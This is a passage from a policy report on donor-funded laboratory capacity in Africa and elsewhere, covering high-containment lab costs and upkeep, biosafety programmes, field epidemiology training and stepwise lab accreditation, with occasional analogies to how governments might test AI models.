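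One participant said that governments usually ask funders for a BSL-4 laboratory first and, when refused, for a BSL-3. The level had become branding, so politicians asked for containment that their countries did not need and could not maintain. This is one person's impression, but other participants raised the same concern. Donors' preferences can add to the problem. At least one donor government would reportedly rather build new facilities than support existing ones, though the representative of another said that it preferred to expand existing facilities. A government that wants to test AI models could make a similar mistake by asking for a national supercomputer when it mainly lacks people who can write and mark tests.

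### Costs and missing inventories

In one set of proceedings, a participant put the cost of BSL-3 laboratories in Zambia and Ethiopia at $35 million, but did not make clear whether this was the total or the cost of each. A country list in the same proceedings records $49 million from the World Bank in 2015 for the Ethiopian Public Health Institute's laboratory. Makerere University in Uganda built a BSL-3 laboratory in 2009 for about $130,000, excluding equipment. The larger sums probably paid for whole institutes with offices, stores and several laboratories, whereas Makerere built a suite of about 30 square metres on the top floor of an existing building.

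Maintaining a high-containment laboratory costs 10–15 per cent of its construction cost every year, according to an industry estimate cited in *Significance of High-Containment Biological Laboratories Performing Work During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. At that rate, within seven to ten years a government will have spent as much on upkeep as the donor spent on construction. Maintenance of Kazakhstan's Central Reference Laboratory, which cost $102 million and opened in 2017, is estimated at $10–15 million a year. That figure may have been calculated from the same percentages, so it is not independent evidence for them.

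Nobody has a reliable list of which laboratories exist, or of which ones work. Frances Sharples, who presented the country list at the workshop, had found 44 BSL-3 laboratories in India, but a director of laboratories in India had recently shown a map of 16. According to the list, the website of one institute in Sri Lanka describes its laboratory as both operating and not operating. Several participants noticed errors in the list about countries they knew.

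Participants disagreed about whether a better list of laboratories would be worth the expense. Those in favour argued that donors cannot place a new laboratory sensibly without knowing what is nearby, and that national regulators cannot inspect buildings they have not heard of. David Harper, who led a project on sustainable laboratories at Chatham House, a British policy institute, thought a complete map was impossible and preferred to check the facts for each decision. Another participant pointed out that where dangerous pathogens are common, staff handle them in whatever room they have, even one at biosafety level 1 (BSL-1). A register of BSL-3 laboratories would therefore miss much of the danger. Recording where people grow viruses and how they store them would be more useful. Harper's approach may be enough for a donor considering one project, but a regulator still needs some kind of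 register.

### The equipment survey of 2019

The best figures on the condition of laboratory equipment come from animal health. Between May and August 2019, the World Organisation for Animal Health sent its 182 member countries a questionnaire of nearly 500 questions. *Global Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratory Equipment Management and Sustainability* (Lasley, Appiah and colleagues, 2023) reports answers from 136 of them. In those countries, 223 veterinary laboratories reported the condition of 68,455 items of 40 common types, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets.

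Laboratories in low-income countries did not properly maintain 74 per cent of their items of equipment, compared with 16 per cent in high-income countries. About 26 per cent of items were out of service, compared with 8 per cent, and 80 per cent were not properly calibrated, compared with 38 per cent. Calibration means checking and adjusting an instrument so that its readings are right. Staff may not notice that a pipette has drifted, because it still dispenses liquid and the test still gives a result. Similarly, an automated judge that nobody has checked on Luganda text will still produce scores.

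Laboratories in low-income countries estimated that donors had provided, on average, 57 per cent of their equipment. The figure was 38 per cent in lower-middle-income countries, 22 per cent in upper-middle-income countries and 1 per cent in high-income countries. Lasley and colleagues conclude that equipment has become a consumable, and that laboratories have little reason to look after it because partners replace it when it breaks.

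The survey does not establish this, because it gives no maintenance rate for donated items to compare with the rate for purchased ones. Low-income countries also have smaller budgets, worse electricity and fewer repair firms, and each of these would lead to neglect no matter who paid for the machine. The barriers laboratories named most often were expensive services, too little money and no service provider in the country.

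Donation is probably not the whole explanation. Even if laboratories in low-income countries neglected every donated item, that would account for only 57 of the 74 percentage points. The other 17 would have to come from the 43 per cent of items that were not donated. About 40 per cent of the equipment these laboratories bought themselves would then be badly maintained too, well above the rate in high-income countries. This calculation is approximate because the donated share is an average of laboratories' own estimates.

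The laboratories supplied all the answers themselves, and low-income countries contributed only 1,512 items. Veterinary laboratories may also differ from those that serve hospitals. Even so, the gap between 74 and 16 per cent is too wide to be the result of careless form-filling, and laboratories had more reason to hide neglect than to invent it. Donations also had clear benefits. Lasley and colleagues note that the resources poor countries received before COVID-19 left their laboratories better equipped than ever to join the response.

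### Three tuberculosis laboratories

Makerere's laboratory was built for a vaccine trial. The Aeras Global TB Vaccine Foundation needed somewhere to test samples from infants and adolescents, so it paid for construction, equipment and staff, while the university supplied the space, water, electricity and an architectural consultant. Ssengooba, Gelderbloem and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility of establishing a biosafety level 3 tuberculosis culture laboratory*, put the total cost at about $530,000, including the first year's supplies. They chose a conventional room because they doubted that anyone in Uganda could repair a prefabricated one.

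The laboratory's work was mostly good. It usually scored 80 per cent or more when outside bodies tested it with samples whose results they already knew. In its busiest year, however, other microbes contaminated 26 per cent of its liquid cultures, above the accepted range of 6–10 per cent. The Aeras studies ended in 2011, and the number of cultures fell from 10,242 that year to 2,712 in 2012.

Aeras paid for one more year and then handed the laboratory to the university, which covered operating costs and the salaries of permanent staff but struggled to pay temporary staff and service the ventilation. The managers set a price for each test and charged other research projects, using the laboratory's record in outside audits to attract them. The fees kept it open, but all the samples it processed between 2010 and 2012 came from research studies, at a time when Uganda had only one public laboratory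 growing tuberculosis cultures for ordinary patients. A laboratory that depends on fees will work for those who can pay, and a centre for testing AI models that depended on research grants or software vendors would face the same pressure.

Nigeria's laboratory was part of the national tuberculosis programme from the start. In 2010 the US President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) paid for a unit made from two 40-foot containers, which the American company Germfree built in Florida and assembled at a training centre in the northern city of Zaria. *Diagnostic system strengthening for drug resistant tuberculosis in Nigeria* (Aliyu, Ezati and colleagues, 2017) reports that several attempts to renovate existing buildings had failed. Setting up the unit cost $870,854, including two generators because the public power supply was erratic. The designers also added cheap, replaceable filters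 to keep Saharan dust out of the expensive ones.

The purchase included a five-year contract for Germfree to service the unit and train local staff. Nigerian engineers worked with the company after installation and then took over, after which Germfree returned only for annual certification and preventive maintenance. By April 2016 the laboratory had tested samples from 11,606 people in 33 states and found 459 cases resistant to several drugs. It had also trained 133 scientists, some of whom later ran the same tests in other regions. Aliyu and colleagues report five years without a break in service. They describe the running cost as a continuing problem but do not give an annual figure.

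In 2015, a foundation of the French Mérieux family donated a container laboratory to Mali's health ministry. The minister inaugurated it that September, but it did not start work until October 2017. Kouriba, Ouwe Missi Oukem-Boyer and colleagues (2018), in *Installing biosafety level 3 containment laboratories in low- and middle-income countries*, trace the delay to funding. The container cost about €330,000, excluding transport and installation, but some of the equipment was still unfunded when the container arrived. The CDC and the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, later paid for it. Each had its own purchasing rules, and the laboratory needed extra staff from the Mérieux Foundation to comply with them. Training had to wait for the equipment, and the organisers nearly lost the training funds.

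A Malian technician now looks after the container, supervised by a specialist in Lyon, and the laboratory expected the Global Fund to keep supplying chemicals. In its first months, the laboratory tested samples from 125 patients. Kouriba and colleagues call its long-term future fragile. But the centre that houses it remained active, and *A Coordinated Public Health Laboratory Response to COVID-19 in Mali* lists the centre among four institutions the health ministry chose for COVID-19 testing.

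People who ran or supported these laboratories wrote all three accounts, and people seldom publish papers about laboratories that fail. Some failures appear only as short entries in the National Academies' country list. Japan donated two BSL-3 containers to veterinary laboratories in Indonesia, but neither worked because the airflow had failed and nobody funded the power. The list also mentions faulty ventilation controls in a modular laboratory in Bangladesh.

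The Zaria laboratory had the most reliable upkeep of the three because PEPFAR bought five years of service and training together with the building. Such contracts are not standard. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Report on the Status of EDPLN BSL-3 in Select Countries* (2016) covers 13 laboratories in 11 countries, all members of a network for dangerous pathogens. Four had no set maintenance budget, and about half depended on foreign specialists to service equipment such as filters and safety cabinets. Participants in Amsterdam said that recipient countries can rarely take over after the usual three to five years of support, and one suggestion was for funders to plan for 10 to 15. Five years was enough in Zaria partly because local engineers started learning immediately and the national programme needed the tests.

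### American threat reduction and the Lugar Center

The United States started its Cooperative Threat Reduction programme in 1991 to secure weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. The programme's biological branch, now the Department of Defense's Biological Threat Reduction Program, began by working at former weapons sites and later helped partner countries store pathogens safely and detect outbreaks. Its best-known project is the Lugar Center in Tbilisi.

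Georgia gained a national reference laboratory that it could hardly have afforded itself. According to the National Academies' list, the laboratory received $100 million in American funding in 2011 and is operating, monitoring and studying human and animal diseases. It handles dangerous pathogens, including the viruses that cause Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever and African swine fever. In early 2020 it ran Georgia's first COVID-19 tests. The Central Reference Laboratory in Almaty, built with help from the same programme, supported Kazakhstan's work on its own COVID-19 vaccine.

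The programme's military funding also made these laboratories a target for accusations. In 2018 Russia's defence ministry accused the United States of developing biological weapons at the Lugar Center. Georgia invited foreign experts to inspect it that November under the Biological Weapons Convention, and they found nothing inconsistent with peaceful work. Russia nevertheless repeated the accusation and in 2022, after invading Ukraine, made similar claims about American-supported laboratories there. The United Nations' disarmament chief told the Security Council that the organisation knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

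The accusations were false, but the security motive made them easier to believe. A foreign defence ministry was paying for guarded buildings that held dangerous pathogens, and the equipment and skills used to diagnose a disease can also help someone spread it. American policy openly combined health and security aims. The rules the United States presented in 2015 for funding such laboratories required a proven need and the ability to maintain the building, but also a commitment to non-proliferation and a check that the project was consistent with US foreign policy. Openness helped Georgia refute the accusations, but it could not stop a government with political reasons to repeat them.

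Security motives can also cause friction between partners who trust each other. According to the National Academies, many recipient countries give the Biological Weapons Convention very low priority and do not see bioterrorism as a risk to them. Some take offence at the word "audit" when it covers their relationship with the donor as well as the accounts, so certain funders say "supervisory assessments" instead. Shared ownership could keep donors involved for longer, but a recipient may feel that it infringes its sovereignty. Concern about hostile rumours also persists. The Global Partnership, a group of governments that funds work against weapons of mass destruction, mentions efforts to protect legitimate biological threat-reduction work across Africa in its *SIMBA project updates July 2026* (2026).

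Foreign help with AI evaluation could attract similar suspicion. Much of the expertise in testing AI models is in government institutes concerned with hacking and weapons, whereas a health ministry mainly wants to know whether a chatbot tells nurses the right dose. If a foreign security agency paid for the testing centre and chose the tests, opponents could easily portray the centre as a means of spying.

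### Fitting the safeguards to the work

Donors who export complete BSL-3 laboratories assume that a pathogen requires the same building everywhere. Dickmann, Sheeley and Lightfoot (2015), in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, set out an alternative that grew out of a Chatham House project with experts from rich and poor countries. They start by asking how much the barrier between a laboratory and its surroundings has to keep in. In one example from an Amsterdam workshop, a field laboratory tests rat urine for Lassa virus in a district where a tenth of the rats already carry it. The staff need protection, but elaborate defences against theft would achieve little because anyone could get the virus from local rats. The requirements would change if the laboratory grew the virus in large quantities.

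The Chatham House framework is a grid. Its columns are staff, methods, materials and money, and its rows are three principles: meet local needs with local people, build trust, and measure the results. A planner fills in each box for a particular project. For money, this might mean working out which local budget will pay for filters, who has agreed to it, and how anyone will notice if the payments stop. Chatham House later developed a tool for the first conversation between a donor and a recipient, with questions about why the country needs a laboratory, what work staff will do there, what the alternatives are and who else the country has approached.

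WHO adopted similar reasoning in the fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, published in December 2020. The third edition, from 2004, had organised its advice around the four biosafety levels. Under the new edition, laboratories assess each procedure by how likely an accident is and how serious the consequences would be. Core requirements, such as good technique, protective clothing and safe waste disposal, are enough for most diagnostic work. Riskier procedures need heightened control measures, which the laboratory selects according to the hazard, and only a very small share of work needs maximum containment. A laboratory may therefore use simple precautions when killing a pathogen for a genetic test and strict ones when growing the same pathogen.

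Some laboratories already worked this way. In Zaria, staff use the BSL-3 containers to grow tuberculosis bacteria but run rapid genetic tests in a separate laboratory in the same complex. A laboratory in Lagos, one of 13 in the WHO African survey, handled dangerous samples in a sealed glove box inside a BSL-2 facility. *Field evaluation of a mobile biosafety laboratory in Senegal* describes a vehicle with a similar sealed cabinet, so staff did not need the protective clothing of a high-containment laboratory. Seven of the 13 African laboratories had no water supply inside the containment area and so did not need a costly system for treating waste water.

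A risk-based approach requires more judgement than a checklist. An inspector can check a door or a pressure gauge against a list, but the quality of a risk assessment depends on the skill of the person who writes it. At a meeting in Abuja, participants from recipient countries said that some of them would need help to acquire that skill. Dickmann and colleagues admit that their framework "requires thinking" and was still an untested draft. Donors could also use "local needs" to justify cheap, unsafe laboratories. The best protection is to set required outcomes, such as no infected staff and no escapes, and let laboratories vary in how they achieve them.

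Testing AI models can follow the same principle. A ministry should examine a chatbot that advises on drug doses more closely than one that gives clinic opening hours, even if both run on the same open-weight model.

### National laws and Africa CDC's programme

A donated laboratory may do little for a country's biosafety score in the Joint External Evaluation (JEE), which has one indicator for the national biosafety system across all sectors and another for training and practice. Even an excellent laboratory does not give a government laws, inspectors or a record of where its pathogens are.

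When WHO's regional office surveyed 11 African countries, only one had national standards for BSL-3 laboratories. Ten of the 13 laboratories were inspected regularly, but none by a government body. Most laboratories relied on outside consultants for certification, and staff often did not know which standard a consultant had applied. In some cases only the construction company knew which guidelines it had followed, and scientists had to guess from the contractor's home country. The donor or its contractor thus had authority over the design, and local staff could not check whether the building met its specification.

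The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, launched an initiative in 2019 to fill these gaps and followed with a plan for 2021–2025. According to Africa CDC's *End-Term Evaluation of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention*, almost three quarters of African countries had shown little or no capacity in biosafety and biosecurity in Joint External Evaluations. The evaluators gathered views from 297 people in 53 of the African Union's 55 member states between April and June 2025.

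The programme did best at regional level. It set up five regional working groups of practitioners and regulators, which met 100 times, and heads of state adopted a common legal framework. By mid-2025, 315 professionals had passed the first level of a new certification course. Ngailo (2026) reports in *Africa CDC Unveils New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Strengthen Health Security* that more than 650 people have been trained and certified since 2022, though the two figures may not cover the same courses. Training has continued under the next plan. In May 2026 the Institut Pasteur de Dakar (2026) taught waste management to 27 people from 15 countries.

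Progress inside countries was slower. By mid-2025 the programme had trained 45 assessors but certified only four institutions that handle high-risk pathogens. Eight countries had compared their laws with the African framework, and seven had drawn up plans to change them. Africa CDC names Zimbabwe and Botswana as among the first to act. Mutesi, Maruta and colleagues describe Zambia, Botswana, Lesotho and Sierra Leone as the first four countries to start turning the framework into national law, in *Domestication of the African regional biosafety and biosecurity legislative framework*. Ministers can endorse a regional text at a summit, but a national law has to pass through several ministries and a parliament, and the government then has to pay for inspectors.

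Trained people had a similar problem when they returned home. Few countries had built the new qualifications into their staffing systems, and mentoring after the courses was weak. Talkmore Maruta of the African Society for Laboratory Medicine, which helps to run the programme, said at the launch of the 2026–2030 strategy that the real measure was whether countries could use these capacities against biological threats. The 2025 evaluation mostly counts meetings, certificates and documents, so it does not show whether they can. Another limitation is that Africa CDC commissioned the evaluation, although the criticisms in it are frank.

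Funding remains the programme's main weakness. Its funders have included Canada, the World Bank, the US CDC and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which also manages biological threat reduction. Africa CDC filled only 40 per cent of the posts it had planned for the work. In *Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative End-of-Phase I Review* (2025), Masuku, who leads the programme, describes sustainability as its largest unresolved challenge, particularly in countries without a strategy or budget of their own. The 2026–2030 strategy calls for governments to pay for more themselves. Africa CDC's *Regional Training and Certification Program for Biosafety and Biosecurity Professionals* (2026) has already opened courses in Dar es Salaam to self-funded participants. This brings in money and speeds up training, but it favours staff of institutions that can afford the fees.

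## Training field epidemiologists and accrediting laboratories in stages

Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETPs) train people who already hold government posts. This mostly avoids the trouble Africa CDC's biosafety trainees had getting their new qualifications recognised at home. African medical laboratories have a comparable scheme, which trains managers in their own workplaces and gives the results a star rating. Both schemes spend much more on people and routines than on buildings and equipment.

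### Learning on real outbreaks

Field epidemiologists find out where an outbreak started, how it is spreading and who is at risk, mostly by interviewing patients and tracing their contacts. The US CDC has trained field epidemiologists since 1951 and began helping other countries train theirs in 1980. Trainees spend about a quarter of the programme in instruction and the rest applying it in their jobs, according to *Field Epidemiology Training Programs (FETP) in the Eastern Mediterranean Region and Bangladesh*. A district officer might learn in class how to check weekly disease reports, then spend several weeks checking reports from local clinics while a mentor reviews the work. Trainees also investigate outbreaks when they occur.

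The training has three tiers, and an officer can start at the lowest and move up later. *US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Its Partners' Contributions* lists their lengths as three months for Frontline, six to nine months for Intermediate and two years for Advanced. The Frontline tier is for district surveillance officers, who receive the first reports of unusual illness. Advanced graduates carried out more than 3,300 outbreak investigations between 2005 and 2016.

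Frontline training spread quickly after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It started in Tanzania in July 2015, and 1,354 people had completed it by the end of 2016. Almost all of them worked for health ministries, in jobs such as nurse, vet and data manager. *Frontline Field Epidemiology Training Programs as a Strategy to Improve Disease Surveillance* reports that by the end of 2016, Sierra Leone, Liberia, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal had trained officers in all or nearly all of their districts. CDC's *Field Epidemiology Training Program (FETP)* page reports that more than 25,000 people have been trained across all tiers since 1980.

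Most graduates seem to stay in public service, at least at first. CDC reports that "up to 80%" of Advanced graduates continue to work in public health in their own countries, which is an upper limit, not an average. In South Africa, 24 of the first 30 graduates worked in the public health sector in 2011, according to *Public health systems strengthening in Africa*. But the first of them had enrolled only in 2007, so this count shows little about where they worked ten years later. Definitions of retention also differ. In *Field Epidemiology Training Programmes in Africa*, Mukanga, Namusisi and colleagues (2010) counted graduates who stayed and worked in their home country. By that definition, an epidemiologist who leaves the ministry for a foreign charity in the same city still counts as retained.

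*Evaluation of Advanced Field Epidemiology Training Programs in the Eastern Mediterranean Region* reports that advisers to the programmes want governments to give graduates suitable posts and better pay. Some also want to turn the certificate into a scientific degree, which would reward trainees but might make it easier for them to leave. A ministry that trains its own AI evaluators will face the same choice, and it will probably be harder, because private companies compete far more for people who can test software than for field epidemiologists.

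Evidence that the training improves disease control is limited. *Evaluating the impact of field epidemiology training programs* (Flint, Housen and colleagues, 2025) found 16 published evaluations of a model that 98 programmes now use. Most were descriptive and measured outputs or fairly short-term results.

Comparing trained with untrained officers is one of the more useful ways to evaluate training. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of the Field Epidemiology Training Program-Frontline in Ethiopia* found that Frontline graduates sent more complete and more punctual surveillance reports and were better at preparing bulletins, but did not differ significantly from untrained officers in some parts of their work. However, supervisors may have sent their best officers for training, and a comparison made at a single time cannot rule that out.

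In Guinea the share of reports that arrived on time rose from 68 to 98 per cent around the time of the first two Frontline cohorts, and the number of health facilities in the surveillance system rose from 450 to 635. *Evaluation of the first two Frontline cohorts* warns against crediting the training with the faster reports. A more credible example of the training's effect is a private clinic that the first cohort brought into the system. In 2017 that clinic supplied the measles outbreak data that the ministry needed to request help from WHO.

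### Ebola in Nigeria, 2014

On 20 July 2014 a sick traveller flying from Liberia brought Ebola to Lagos, a Nigerian city of 21 million people. The virus later reached Port Harcourt, another large city. Yet Nigeria had only 20 confirmed or probable cases and eight deaths, and it was free of the disease three months after the flight. Two separate programmes contributed to this success, although people often cite it as proof of what field epidemiology training can do.

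Nigeria based the organisation of its Ebola response on its polio programme. It had declared polio an emergency in 2012 and set up an emergency operations centre, where one manager directs teams with defined tasks. *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, an early report on the response, says officials quickly built an Ebola centre on the same pattern. Leaders and staff from the polio programme helped to run it. Under its direction, health workers opened a treatment unit within 14 days, 2,300 staff received training, and screeners checked more than 150,000 people at airports. Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola*, also credit the polio programme's experience and infrastructure.

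In the first week after laboratories confirmed the disease, 13 trainees, graduates and trainers from the field epidemiology programme joined the response, all with experience in epidemiology and infection control. Over the next two weeks, CDC helped to mobilise 40 physicians whom the programme had trained. These figures come from *Ebola in West Africa*, an account of CDC's own part in the epidemic. The programme had been training Nigerians since 2008, so the country did not have to bring in all of these people from abroad.

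Much of the work was tracing everyone who had met a patient and checking them for symptoms. Teams followed 894 contacts and made about 18,500 in-person visits. Some contacts fell ill, and the visits let staff identify them immediately. *Contact tracing following outbreak of Ebola virus disease in urban settings* (Fawole, Dalhat and colleagues, 2017) attributes the success of the tracing to skilled staff, good logistics and electronic tools. The paper is also a training exercise for later epidemiologists.

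Nigeria also had advantages that had little to do with either programme. Doctors recognised the first case quickly, whereas in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone the virus had spread for weeks before anyone diagnosed it. *An account of the Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria* also stresses the leadership of the Lagos State government and help from private companies. WHO staff wrote the paper that credits the polio programme, and staff of the training programme helped to write the one on contact tracing, so each group had some reason to emphasise its own contribution. The two accounts are compatible, because the centre needed people who already knew how to investigate an outbreak, and the fifty-three epidemiologists would have achieved less without a centre to direct them.

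Nigeria had paid for both groups for purposes other than Ebola. Similarly, governments could prepare for failures of AI models by giving an existing cyber-incident team some practice in testing models and the authority to help any ministry whose chatbot fails.

### Zero to five stars

Epidemiologists depend on laboratories to confirm the cause of an outbreak. The international standard for medical laboratories is ISO 15189, and a laboratory is accredited when an independent body inspects it and finds that it complies. In May 2013, only two government-owned medical laboratories in the 48 countries of sub-Saharan Africa outside South Africa were accredited. Full accreditation was too distant a goal to guide a hospital laboratory that lacked written procedures, so WHO's African office and its partners divided the process into stages.

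The result was the Stepwise Laboratory Quality Improvement Process Towards Accreditation (SLIPTA). Auditors score each laboratory on a 275-point checklist, with 12 sections covering matters such as equipment, staff, purchasing, record-keeping and error correction. The percentage of points determines the number of stars, which are valid for two years. A laboratory with five stars should then apply for accreditation. *Review of the Stepwise Laboratory Quality Improvement Process Towards Accreditation (SLIPTA)* (Datema, Oskam and colleagues, 2020) counted the ratings of all 314 laboratories officially audited by April 2019.

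| Stars | Share of points | Laboratories, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 55% | 37 |
| 1 | 55–64% | 73 |
| 2 | 65–74% | 101 |
| 3 | 75–84% | 75 |
| 4 | 85–94% | 25 |
| 5 | 95% or more | 3 |

A laboratory must score at least 55 per cent in a self-audit to enter. Official auditors nevertheless scored 37 laboratories below that, so some had probably overrated themselves, as governments did in their reports on outbreak readiness.

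The checklist gives too many points for some kinds of work. A laboratory earns five points for writing 36 procedures but six for listing its documents, dating them properly and keeping them where staff can reach them. Only 22 per cent of the points are for finding and correcting the laboratory's own mistakes. Datema and colleagues recommend making key items compulsory for each star, so that a laboratory cannot earn stars from the easiest points alone.

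A companion programme, Strengthening Laboratory Management Toward Accreditation (SLMTA), teaches staff how to raise their scores. It began in 2009 and consists of three workshops, usually spread over 12 to 18 months. After each workshop, participants return to their laboratory and carry out an improvement project, with visits from supervisors or mentors. They might try to return results to doctors faster or reduce the number of samples rejected for bad labelling. One laboratory in Botswana cut its losses from expired chemicals from $18,000 a year to $40. Auditors score each laboratory at the start and end of the programme.

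*Evidence from 617 laboratories in 47 countries for SLMTA-driven improvement* (Yao and Luman, 2014) reports that average scores rose from 39 to 64 per cent in the 302 laboratories that had finished the programme, and the share with no stars fell from 85 to 30 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and auditors in the early years had no formal certification. According to *The SLMTA programme*, the training's designers matched each checklist item to a workshop activity, so participants know exactly which action earns which points. This helps busy managers, but it also means that part of the increase may reflect familiarity with the checklist.

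Of 1,643 participating laboratories in 56 countries, more than 400, or about a quarter, have achieved accreditation, according to *Building a Stronger Laboratory Workforce to Advance Quality and Accreditation*, a 2026 article from the International Association of National Public Health Institutes (IANPHI). Not every laboratory needs accreditation. Uganda's health ministry, for example, set a target of three stars for general hospitals and five for reference laboratories.

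### Getting stalled laboratories moving

Kenya's laboratory accreditation programme had plenty of money and a working management system, yet after seven years fewer than 10 per cent of its 140 or so participating laboratories were accredited. In 2017 a task force picked 39 that had made no progress for at least two years. It first met county health directors and hospital heads to secure their support. Mentors then spent 100 days working on the faults that an audit had found in each laboratory, and donors paid for some repairs that the hospitals could not afford. Within two years 34 of the 39 were accredited, according to Makokha, Ondondo and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing accreditation outcomes for medical laboratories*.

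Tanzania's health ministry redesigned the training in 2018. It added three weeks on the skills that laboratories found hardest, such as tracing an error to its cause, and supplied standard documents that each laboratory could adapt. It also asked hospitals to apply for a place, because many directors had taken little interest when the ministry chose the laboratories itself. Torokaa, Massambu and colleagues (2026) report in *Strengthening laboratory management towards accreditation in Tanzania* that, among laboratories that reached at least three stars, 3 of 17 went on to accreditation under the old training and 47 of 64 under the new.

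The redesign probably accounts for only part of the success. Torokaa and colleagues acknowledge that the hospitals that applied were probably better prepared and more willing, and some laboratories had already received years of training under the old version. Accreditation also remained concentrated in larger hospitals. In regional referral hospitals, 24 of 28 laboratories achieved it, compared with 15 of 81 in district hospitals.

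Still, both countries made rapid progress after they involved the people who control hospital budgets. A laboratory manager can learn in a workshop that a refrigerator needs replacing, but usually cannot authorise the purchase. An AI evaluator in a ministry would be in much the same position after finding a fault in a chatbot that a more senior official had bought.

### When the mentors leave

The best evidence on what happens after training ends comes from Rwanda. In *Quality and resilience of clinical laboratories in Rwanda*, Rusanganwa, Nzabahimana and Evander (2024) followed 47 laboratories for up to ten years. All improved during the programme, from an average of 35 per cent to 66 per cent in about a year. Afterwards, they received different amounts of support.

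Five referral laboratories, which serve the largest hospitals or the whole country, had mentors until 2012, when they averaged 86 per cent. By 2017 their average had fallen to 65 per cent. Thirty-seven district laboratories had mentors for only about a year. Their average fell from 65 to 57 per cent by 2019, and 26 of the 37 got worse.

Five district laboratories near the borders did much better. They kept their mentors until 2016, received bonuses for good scores until 2015, and were audited every year until 2019. Their average score rose from 71 per cent at the end of the initial programme to 87 per cent in 2015. Rusanganwa and colleagues write that the laboratories maintained this level, but their figures show a drop to 72 per cent in 2017, after the bonuses and mentoring had stopped, and then a recovery. The paper gives an average of 86.6 per cent for 2019, which is probably a misprint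 because the confidence interval beside it, 74.1 to 87.0, centres on about 80.6.

These five laboratories ended at 81 per cent, still ten points above where the initial programme had left them, while most of the others had slipped back. Their recovery after 2017 suggests that yearly audits may be enough to maintain a laboratory's quality once its staff have had long mentoring. However, this is a very small, non-random sample. The five laboratories were part of a project to control epidemics in border areas and had a five-year improvement plan that the others lacked.

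*From grass to grace* describes a sharp fall in the score of a hospital laboratory in Bamenda, Cameroon, 15 months after the last workshop. Staff had treated their earlier, higher score as the end of the effort, and they could not keep up with reviewing the new documents they had written. After the bad result they worked harder and improved again in several areas.

Earlier figures looked more encouraging. Yao and Luman found that 62 per cent of 92 laboratories had improved further when auditors returned, but half of the return visits took place within 11 months. Datema and colleagues point out that any audit is a snapshot and suggest giving laboratories only short notice, enough to arrange the visit but not to tidy up for it. They also suggest deducting points for anything that has lapsed since the previous audit.

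### Samples with known contents

External quality assessment checks a laboratory's work without relying on its files. An outside organisation sends samples to many laboratories without telling them what the samples contain. Staff test the samples and send back their results for the organisation to mark.

WHO and South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases have run such a programme for African laboratories since 2002. *The WHO AFRO external quality assessment programme (EQAP)* describes three shipments a year to more than 90 laboratories in 45 countries. Each bacteriology shipment contains six samples that imitate patient specimens. The laboratory must identify the bacteria and may also have to report which antibiotics kill them. Between 2011 and 2016, the organisms included those that cause typhoid and one form of meningitis, according to *External Quality Assessment of Bacterial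 Identification and Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing*. The programme costs $150,000 a year, or less than $1,700 per laboratory.

Sending a laboratory samples whose contents are already known tests its competence more directly than inspecting its documents. A well-written procedure for identifying typhoid does not show that staff can carry it out. If the laboratory receives typhoid bacteria and reports something harmless, it has made a mistake that could kill a patient in a real case. AI evaluators could train the same way, by practising on models with planted faults.

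It also offers a way to check whether higher checklist scores mean better work. *A comprehensive review of the SLMTA literature part 2* (Luman, Yao and Nkengasong, 2014) reports such results for two Kenyan laboratories that went through the management training. Between 2010 and 2013, the share of correct answers rose from 60 to 100 per cent in the first and from 47 to 87 per cent in the second. Two laboratories are a small sample, and successful ones are more likely to publish. Patients also need more from a laboratory than accurate tests, and in the second one the share of their feedback forms containing complaints rose from 3 to 22 per cent over the last year, possibly because staff had left.

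These tests can miss a laboratory's weaknesses. Staff usually know that a parcel is a test, so they can give it to their best technician or repeat the work until they are sure. The test samples arrive correctly labeled, whereas a real sample may carry another patient's name. Whoever prepares the samples also determines which weaknesses the test can reveal.

For a long time, most sets of test samples came from commercial suppliers outside Africa, with high shipping costs and frequent delays, according to *Quality assurance for HIV point-of-care testing and treatment monitoring assays*. CDC has since handed over production of the HIV samples for Nigeria to a university laboratory in Dakar, Senegal, and a research centre in the Nigerian city of Jos distributes them. *Implementing quality assurance for laboratory-based and point-of-care HIV testing in Nigeria* reports that the number of Nigerian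 laboratories taking part in the tests for infant HIV grew from one in 2006 to 23.

### Costs, staff turnover and donors

The cost of improving a laboratory depends heavily on what it lacks at the start. Ghana's programme cost about $40,000 per laboratory, including $24,000 for mentoring. Zimbabwe spent about $5,800 per laboratory with foreign trainers, but that excludes mentoring and local salaries. Mozambique's national tuberculosis laboratory needed nearly $1.9 million to achieve accreditation, including $1.5 million for renovation and new equipment. *Mozambique's journey toward accreditation of the National Tuberculosis Reference Laboratory* puts the cost of keeping the accreditation at about $207,000, apparently per year.

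Local trainers save money if they stay in their posts. In *Weighing the costs*, Shumba, Nzombe and colleagues (2014) estimate that Zimbabwe would pay $58,000 for every 12 laboratories with foreign trainers and $15,000 with local ones, after an initial $86,000 to train 20 local trainers. The country would recover that investment with the second group of laboratories and save $258,000 over 120 laboratories. But if the new trainers leave or the ministry transfers them, it has to pay to train replacements. Shumba and colleagues therefore suggest an agreement not to reassign them for two years.

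Donors have paid for most of this work, which makes it vulnerable when they cut their budgets. The American AIDS programme PEPFAR was the main funder of the laboratory training in its first years, and nearly all the early participants provided HIV services. Datema and colleagues found that French- and Portuguese-speaking countries had less access to the training, which may be because PEPFAR worked mainly in English-speaking ones. In 2026 CDC and IANPHI trained 40 new trainers from 16 West African countries, 24 of them at a workshop for French speakers. Germany paid for a course for auditors in the same region in 2025, as Nzombe reports in *Strengthening Laboratory Quality Systems Across Africa*.

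A government that loses its donors could still afford some of the routines. Zimbabwe's final audits cost about $1,540 per laboratory when auditors flew in from other countries, but only $29 plus normal salaries when trained local staff did them.

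## The Global Health Security Agenda, the Pandemic Fund and the 2025 aid cuts

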